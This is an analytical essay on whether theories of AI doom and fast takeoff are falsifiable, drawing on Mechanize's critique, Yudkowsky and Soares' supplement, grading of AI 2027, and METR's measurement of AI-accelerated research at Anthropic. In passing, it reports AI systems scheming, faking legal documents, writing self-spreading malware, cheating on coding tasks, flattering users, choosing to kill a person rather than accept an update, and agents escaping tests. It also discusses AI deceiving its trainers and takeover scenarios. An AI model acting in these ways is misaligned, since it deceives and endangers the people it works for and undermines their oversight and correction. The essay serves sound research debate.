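The examples show that Barnett was wrong to treat the reply as a mere excuse. They also show that its defenders need a well-supported theory in which the outcome depends little on the route. Soares offered a candidate on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He argued that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." That argument applies to many routes. But whether the AIs will care about people depends on how companies train them, so the outcome still depends partly on the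 route.

One participant compared superintelligence to flight. Leonardo da Vinci could guess that people would fly, centuries before anyone built a working aircraft, because he had seen birds do it. Human intelligence likewise shows that intelligence is physically possible, and we have no reason to think that ours is the maximum. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He denied that this justifies a figure of 80 per cent, and he was clearly right, because watching birds could not tell Leonardo when people would fly or how many would die doing it.

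### Falsifiability as a relation between two theories

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". After talking to Barnett in person, he argued that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. In his view, calling a theory of doom unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival theory, which makes the rival just as unfalsifiable.

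In terms of Bayes' rule, suppose that for every observation E that anyone could make before some time T,

P(E given doom) = P(E given no doom)

Every Bayes factor before T is then 1, so each side should keep its prior odds. Kokotajlo thought that critics in this position should say that they prefer their own theory on priors or for some other reason, and that they don't expect evidence to change that before it is too late.

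Martin Randall, another participant, answered that falsifiability is not symmetric, because a claim can be unfalsifiable even if its denial is falsifiable. He also imagined three theories, one implying that the sky is green, one that it is not green, and one that it could be either. All three make different predictions, so none is unfalsifiable in Kokotajlo's sense. But a theory is ordinarily called falsifiable if some observation could contradict it, and no observation of the sky's colour could contradict the third. Randall suggested calling theories that make all the same predictions *indistinguishable*, and keeping "unfalsifiable" for theories that nothing could contradict.

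Kokotajlo replied that strict contradiction is too demanding a standard. The main theories in cosmology allow a tiny probability of almost any experience, because random fluctuations could in principle produce a brain having that experience. No observation strictly contradicts these theories, yet cosmologists test them all the time by accumulating evidence. Randall thought a theory could include the assumption that its believers are not such brains.

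Randall is right about how people use the word. Kokotajlo is also right about how evidence works, because a theory that allows any colour of sky loses probability only to a rival that predicted the actual colour. A critic who counts vagueness against the theory of doom therefore has to name a rival that predicted events better. "AI will be fine" doesn't qualify if it allows as many outcomes as the theory of doom does.

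Randall's ordinary sense of the word also helps the critics less than it seems to. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a bold claim, and it would be contradicted if someone built a superintelligence and people were still alive some years later. Its denial is harder to refute, because nobody would be left to record the result. But testing the claim is dangerous, and the result would come too late to guide a decision about whether to run the test.

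In the same discussion, a defender of MIRI complained that critics had changed their objection. Most people had at first rejected both MIRI's claim that AGI was coming and its claim that AGI would kill everyone. Once AGI began to look likely, many of them accepted the first claim and called the second unfalsifiable. MIRI does deserve credit for its forecast of AGI over people who thought AGI was impossible this century, but not over people such as Christiano, who also expected powerful AI but gave doom a much lower probability.

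To find out how testable MIRI's early claims had been, Randall extracted predictions from its first blog post, a 2007 piece on the power of intelligence. These included that an AI can get money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. He thought the predictions had aged very well. Predictions of this form can come true, though they can't fail by any particular date. If the language models of 2025 had had no charisma, for example, that would not have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic.

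Kokotajlo also used falsifiability to judge people. He contrasted fortune-tellers, who avoid saying anything their clients don't already expect, with good forecasters, who look for disagreements and bet on them. By this standard, he thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI, including himself. When he asked whether Barnett would bring the same charge against him, Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years.

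Kokotajlo describes his views on AGI as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. If Barnett can call Kokotajlo's version testable and MIRI's untestable, his complaint must be mostly about how MIRI's researchers have presented their view, and only partly about the view itself.

### If evidence raised MIRI's confidence, it could have lowered it

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued that MIRI's theory must have been falsifiable all along. MIRI's researchers seemed to have become more confident over the years. If observations had made them more confident, then by conservation of expected evidence, other observations would have made them less confident. Turner had found that people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny this, and he thought they couldn't do so while also treating the success of language models as a reason to be more worried.

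One reply was that people can learn without observing anything. A mathematician, for example, can come to know a theorem just by thinking about it. Similarly, MIRI's researchers might have become more confident because they thought the problem through and found it harder than they had expected.

This is a fair objection to Turner's argument as he stated it, but it does little to defend MIRI. A mathematician who starts looking for a proof doesn't know whether she will find one or a counterexample. If failing to solve the problem of controlling AI raised MIRI's confidence in doom, progress on it would have lowered that confidence. Critics can reasonably ask what progress would have been enough.

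Another participant partly answered that question for himself. He had changed his view mostly because other people's hopes for making AI safe had turned out to have visible flaws, and he often found their reasons for optimism invalid. He therefore predicted that there would still be no clear theory of how to align AI, and that people would go on agreeing on views that their arguments didn't justify. A clear theory of alignment would count against him, which is more than most of MIRI's defenders had offered Barnett. His second prediction is much weaker evidence because he would be judging the arguments himself.

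### Mechanize on the motives of AI

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three are co-founders of Mechanize, which works on automating people's jobs with AI. The company would lose its business if governments halted advanced AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares urge. The essay opens by saying that critics accuse Mechanize of work that will destroy the world. The company's stake in the dispute is a reason to check the essay's claims carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the book's theory is testable.

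The essay is mainly about motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies can't control what an AI ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which in effect trained people to pass on their genes. People did so quite reliably until they invented birth control. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful may have strange drives that make it helpful only under familiar conditions.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory supported by evidence about current systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand proof from an existing superintelligence, but they argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They find it telling that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

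A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that arguments about AI risk often have to be logical rather than empirical, because the behaviour in question may not appear, or may be trivial to control, until AI is very capable. The reader argued that if a person can think of a strategy for deceiving an AI's trainers, a future AI might think of it too, even though current models can't. The reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial.

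The reply is sound up to a point, and it fits Yudkowsky's argument that a weak AI would not risk getting caught. If the theory doesn't expect current AIs to plot, their good behaviour is no evidence against it. But a defender who says this also can't use most of what current AIs do as evidence for the theory, which then depends on the quality of the argument about training.

Barnett and colleagues attack that argument directly, and this is probably the most useful part of their essay. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, which companies use to train AI, adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They therefore think it is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution, and someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will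 very probably condemn it too.

One reader thought this missed the problem, because many different sets of values would fit the same training data, and adjusting each parameter separately doesn't determine which of them the AI gets. The disagreement is about how values learned in training carry over to new situations. Researchers can study that in models far weaker than a superintelligence, so it is strange for either side to call it untestable.

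### What the book's authors count as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss current models most fully in the online supplement to their book, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. They concede that AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. A deeply helpful AI and one with strange drives would both act that way in ordinary conditions, so they look at unusual ones. They list six cases:

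- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that could spread by itself.
- Nine of ten models in an Anthropic test showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, from the company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
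- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several models encouraged users' delusions.

They write that the list looks just like what their theory of alien drives predicts, and unlike the predictions of the theory that making AI nice is easy.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all six cases show human failings. Hitler was human, and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They conclude that the list is better evidence of human drives than of alien ones. This answer fits the six cases fairly well, but the same page of the supplement has a second list, in which conversations between language models turn into gibberish and Claude 3.5 Sonnet keeps walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them, which few people would do. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader of Barnett and colleagues thought the question was a distraction, since a person who became superintelligent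 might be dangerous too.

Because Yudkowsky and Soares cite the six cases as evidence for their theory, they must also count passed tests as evidence against it. Suppose their theory gives an 80 per cent chance that a stress test will catch a model doing something like blackmail, and the rival theory gives 40 per cent. Catching a model doing it would double the odds in favour of alien drives. A pass should cut those odds to a third, because it has a probability of 20 per cent on their theory and 60 per cent on the rival.

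The supplement omits that other half of the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies repeatedly train them to seem friendly. Ordinary friendliness is weak evidence, since both theories predict it. But they add that modern methods can train only for nice surface behaviour, which would let them discount a clean stress test too. If passing a test shows only nice surface behaviour, failing one can't show much about what is underneath either, unless they explain why failures are more revealing.

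Failures may deserve more weight than passes, because a company puts great effort into removing bad behaviour and what remains may show how hard it is to remove. But a pass would still count for something, and the page names no result that would make its authors less confident. One participant in an online discussion of the Mechanize essay was fairly sure that these authors would not have changed their minds even if none of the cases had happened, and inferred that their theory doesn't really depend on such evidence.

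Barnett and colleagues compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is poisoning everyone. Most imaginable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, they argue, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence. It is implausible because we know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. We have only a few years' experience of chatbots and none of superintelligence, so the comparison again relies on a prior that the other side doesn't share.

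The supplement treats apparently good news in a similar way. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* discusses a finding that some people read as a sign that an AI's good qualities tend to occur together. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a language model switches easily between personas, and that what matters is the machinery that chooses among them. Even if the model had a concept of goodness worth pursuing, they write, nobody knows how to make an AI pursue it reliably. Their response explains why the finding doesn't solve the problem, but not why it shouldn't make the problem look somewhat easier.

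They also warn that lessons from language models may not apply to superintelligence at all, since a new breakthrough could produce AI that hardly resembles these models. If so, both the six cases and the good news become weaker evidence. A defender of Yudkowsky had made much the same point in the 2024 discussion, arguing that ChatGPT can refute a prediction about superintelligence only if it is a good guide to how superintelligence will work. That is correct, and the same condition applies when ChatGPT is used to confirm a prediction.

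S.K., a LessWrong user, replied to the Mechanize essay passage by passage in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. S.K. answered the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares tell parables where they should state premises by calling Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that harms how people perceive his arguments but not their relevance to reality. S.K. is right about the arguments themselves, but critics can't test a premise they have to guess from a parable, so the quirk is partly responsible for the charge of unfalsifiability.

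### One try, at any speed

The Mechanize essay also discusses gradual progress. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers must align AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, using methods that must then work on the first try once it is. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp line between before and after. They point to Microsoft, which no one could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can see problems and fix them. They credit such repeated adjustment with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

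This is a case for slower takeoff. Its objection is that the book offers no evidence for the sharp line, not that the line is untestable. A long middle period would be visible and would contradict anyone who had predicted a jump. The essay's charge of unfalsifiability is about the motives of AI, so people who quote it against fast takeoff misapply it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think their conclusion requires a sudden jump in AI capability. They compare AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their captors once grown, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about how dragons mature. A reader of their essay made Yudkowsky and Soares's point without the analogy, arguing that at any rate of progress there will be a first time an AI can overpower people, and that what engineers learned from weaker systems will have to hold true then.

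If AI ever becomes dangerous, there must be a first dangerous system. Speed still matters, because it affects how closely the last safe system resembles that one. If only a week of ordinary progress separates the two, researchers can learn a lot about the dangerous system by testing the safe one, unless the AI behaves well only because it can't yet win.

### Warning shots

The theory's proponents will be tempted to claim alarming incidents that come before doom as confirmation, but how much credit they deserve depends on what they said beforehand. In August 2025, before the AI security incidents of 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares discussed such events in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement. Their short answer was "Maybe." They wrote that it was not easy to predict whether major events would raise more alarm about AI.

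They were more definite about what such an event would look like. It would probably be unclear, and it would almost necessarily come from an AI much less capable than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt. They thought AIs might show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while still too weak to be dangerous, and compared AI's progress to that of primates, which did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon when they were a tenth of the way to becoming human.

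Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks a real company. Yudkowsky and Soares could say they had warned of AIs that try to escape and had expected such attempts to become more competent. They would gain credit against someone who had thought AI would never do this. But they had declined to predict a major incident, so they could not claim this one as a successful forecast, and a year without one would not have counted against them.

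They allowed for almost any human reaction. They thought humanity had mostly shrugged off the signs so far, and would not be surprised if it responded to a clear disaster minimally or in a way that backfired. They also said that a minor disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the United States to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq. This is reasonable as practical advice, because they wanted governments to prepare for every case. But the forecast allows so many outcomes that either a ban or a minimal response would be little evidence of whether they are right about doom.

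## Fast-takeoff forecasts that made dated or measurable predictions, 2025 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares would not say what to expect before superintelligence, but other people who expect a fast takeoff have published forecasts with dates and numbers. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Researchers have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the closest equivalent in this field to Fermi's neutron count.

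### AI 2027 and its grades

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs that are especially good at AI research. Early in 2027 these AIs can do all of OpenBrain's programming, and by the end of the year the company has a superintelligence. Before this takeoff, by 2026, the leading company already has revenue of $55 billion a year and a value of $2.5 trillion.

A story with this much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland accepted this in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each one is unlikely, a view similar to Popper's.

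In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents spread among programmers.

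| Subject | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score fell well short of the forecast. The best model scored 72 per cent when the forecast was made, and the top score then rose by 2.5 points instead of the expected 13.

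AI also sped up software research less than the AI Futures Project had predicted. In a reply to a reader, the project said it had assumed too large a speed-up for early 2025 because METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The project thought that AI had only reached the scenario's starting level by the end of the year. After a critic discussed the low score on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders replied that it mostly reflected this correction rather than slow improvement since early 2025.

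That explanation may well be right, but it shows how much discretion authors have when they grade their own predictions. METR's *time horizon* is another example. It measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the authors' original graph predicted. They then found an error in the graph, and progress was 1.04 times as fast as the corrected curve predicted. However, they did not use more flattering averages that were available. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. They also published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can redo the grading.

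It is harder to tell how much these grades bear on takeoff. Most of the graded numbers concern the pace of progress, and someone who expects a slow takeoff could have made the same forecasts for revenue and computing power. Even people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, noted in its review of forecasts for 2025 that some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. It called this a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize.

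The prediction about research is different because the scenario's takeoff depends on it. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If that multiplier had stayed near 1 while models kept improving, there would have been little reason to expect the rest of the scenario, however much money AI companies earned.

### Moving the date

When the scenario ran late, the authors kept it but lengthened its schedule. The takeoff was originally due to begin 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, with about a year from there to superintelligence. Lifland's was the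 early 2030s, with about two years to superintelligence.

Stretching a schedule every year could become an evasion of the kind Lakatos complained about. As a safeguard, the authors first check whether events are going in a different direction altogether, and each new schedule includes dates that can also fail. But they guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027, so a believer could get through most of the test period with little pressure to reconsider.

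The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI Futures Project reversed direction and shortened its timelines in November 2026, after METR published new measurements of AI research. He says he disagrees with the project, and gives less than a 50 per cent chance to an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027.

### The research feedback as a sum

Tom Davidson studies how AI could speed up its own development at Forethought, a research non-profit. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest advances in AI. A company with an AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it, and each generation of AI could design the next.

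Suppose that people alone would make one unit of progress, and that each unit improves AI enough to cause g further units. Those units cause more in turn, and the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The same sum gives the neutron count in a nuclear pile below criticality. If g is 0.2, feedback adds a quarter to the progress people would have made alone. At 0.5 it doubles that progress, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. The total is finite only while g is below 1. Above 1, each round of progress is larger than the last, and AI would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or chips.

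How large g can get depends partly on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Forethought's researchers measure this by asking how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Call that number r. Software is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less computing power. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so

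time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows toward a halt. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take software efficiency and research inputs each to have roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about 1, close to the dividing line. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth at the frontier that range from 2.5 to 10 times a year. With the same growth in research inputs, r could be anything from 0.8 to 2.1, so we can't yet tell from these estimates whether fully automated research would keep accelerating or slow down.

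Shortages could also weaken the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines a shortage of training data and concludes that it would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

### How strong is the loop now?

People still do much of the work in AI research, so the loop today depends on how much a better model helps them. Cunningham's group measures models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score based on many benchmarks. On past trends, making algorithms twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points. If each point raised research productivity by 15 per cent, a 4.5-point gain would roughly double research effort, and with r at 1 that would produce another doubling of efficiency. g therefore reaches 1 when each point raises productivity by 15 per cent.

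Their rough estimate of the actual value is 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had not been shown to help programmers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, one doubling of efficiency leads to 0.56 of another, so g is about 0.56 and feedback multiplies long-run progress by about 2.3.

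This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. If the real gain was twofold, g was only 0.28. But if efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, a figure from one of their listed sources, the same fourfold gain would put g at about 1.2, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

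The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, his guest post from September 2026, estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts g in the sum between 0.1 and 0.2. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

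In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

### METR's report of November 2026

Two months later there was better evidence of an acceleration. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published their report on 5 November. Its main result, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

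METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely made important contributions on its own. Many also said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

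If AI caused four fifths of the increase, it has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which a steady g of about 0.4 would produce. That value is well above Naam's range and somewhat below the figure from the engineers' survey, but still below 1. A loop with g above 1 would also pass through a doubling on its way to much higher speeds, so a doubled pace does not show whether the loop can sustain itself.

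To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the pace keeps rising when money and chips do not. This is hard to judge in Anthropic's case. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind object that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose writer works at OpenAI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, since a company also uses compute for experiments and for running the AIs that help its researchers. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to AI coding assistance grew a hundredfold in six months of 2026.

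METR's figure resembles one in *AI 2027*, which predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The two figures measure different things, because METR compared Anthropic's overall progress with an earlier period, while the scenario compared research with and without AI. Still, the scenario's takeoff depended most on this speedup, and in February actual progress on it had looked well behind the forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi now considers Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

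### What would count against a near takeoff

Critics of fast takeoff had long asked for numbers that could turn out to be wrong, and these measurements provide them. Cunningham and Naam state a threshold for the feedback loop. The entries for METR and Anthropic in the last column follow from the sum, since a loop of constant strength below 1 would raise the pace to a new level, where it would stay.

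| Measure | Who measured it | Latest value | Evidence against a near takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Cunningham and colleagues, from Anthropic engineers' own estimates | 9% | Stays below 15% as models improve |
| Strength of the loop, where 1 is self-sustaining | Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | Stays well below 1 |
| Anthropic's pace relative to its earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 | Levels off near 2, or falls |
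| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | 26% | Nears 100% with no further gain in pace |

The last of these would be especially hard for a believer in fast takeoff to explain. If Claude led nearly all of Anthropic's research and models still improved only twice as fast as they did in 2025, then AI research would depend on something other than the supply of researchers. This test may come soon, since one commentator whom Zvi quotes extrapolates Anthropic's index to near full automation by the end of 2027.

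None of these measures depends on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and point out that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. So a fast-takeoff theorist can reasonably forecast g instead of revenue.

Passing 1 would not settle how fast the takeoff was. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number R for AI research, which compares the gain that better AI brings to later research with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small extra improvement grows from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1. However much money a company spends, it can't double faster than

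doubling time = delay × ln 2 / ln R

where the delay is the time before an improvement returns as a better AI researcher. With a delay of six months, an R of 1.1 gives a doubling time of at least three and a half years, and an R of 1.5 gives about ten months. Yudkowsky's takeoff in weeks or hours would need a far shorter delay, a far larger R, or both.

### A loop that strengthens suddenly

A believer in fast takeoff can object that low readings today prove little because the loop may strengthen all at once. There is good reason to expect something like this, because the work people must still do limits how fast research can go. If AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast when people must do a tenth of the work, and a hundred times as fast when they must do a hundredth. Most of the gain would come at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks. Cunningham and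 colleagues agree that the gain per ECI point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

This makes measurements from 2026 weaker evidence about 2028, but the theory remains testable because the share of work that people still do can be measured. If that share falls steadily, the final jump should not be a complete surprise.

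A sudden gain might also be short-lived. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, even making that one free would only double overall efficiency. Further progress would then depend on the other process. Burtsev likewise finds that a loop can rise above 1 for a while, then fall back as discoveries become harder.

He also shows that data from any single company may not reveal that the threshold has been crossed. If two companies' own loops each have a strength of 0.6, and half of each gain at one carries over to the other, each company looks safely below 1, but together they have a strength of 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. A report on Anthropic alone could miss this. In the minimal version of his model, a loop can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

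### Laboratories that measure themselves

Nearly all the data come from companies with an interest in the result. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much research they lead, and its engineers supplied the fourfold estimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, in METR's view, was that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the level of risk.

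METR's November report is an improvement because outsiders drew the conclusions. But Anthropic could redact whatever it liked, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

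That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement, whereas Fermi's colleagues could look at his counts. METR says that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't see some of the evidence until later. METR's estimate rose from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9 once it included models that Anthropic had not released.

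### Do these forecasts rescue the older theories?

These forecasts show that an advocate of fast takeoff can say in advance what would count against the theory, but not that Yudkowsky did so in 2008. In some ways they contradict him. Anthropic's models mostly help people rather than work alone, which fits his expectation that weak AI would stall if left to improve itself. But he did not predict that such help would double a company's pace of progress, or that AI would be earning over $100 billion a year at the time. Both should count against the expectation of a takeoff from a nearly unchanged world.

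The measurements also don't test every theory. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, so a weak loop in research on language models would be little evidence against his theory.

Some of the same evidence also supports the slow view. METR has reported something close to the first doubling in the speed of AI progress that Christiano predicted in 2021, although at one company rather than across the field. Both he and Kokotajlo expected this on the way to powerful AI, so it gives little reason to favor one's view over the other's. It does support their shared picture of a feedback loop that runs through ordinary research over the older picture of a program that rewrites itself.

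They may no longer disagree much. Zvi reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. If world output doesn't double over a four-year period before that, takeoff will have been fast by his own test.
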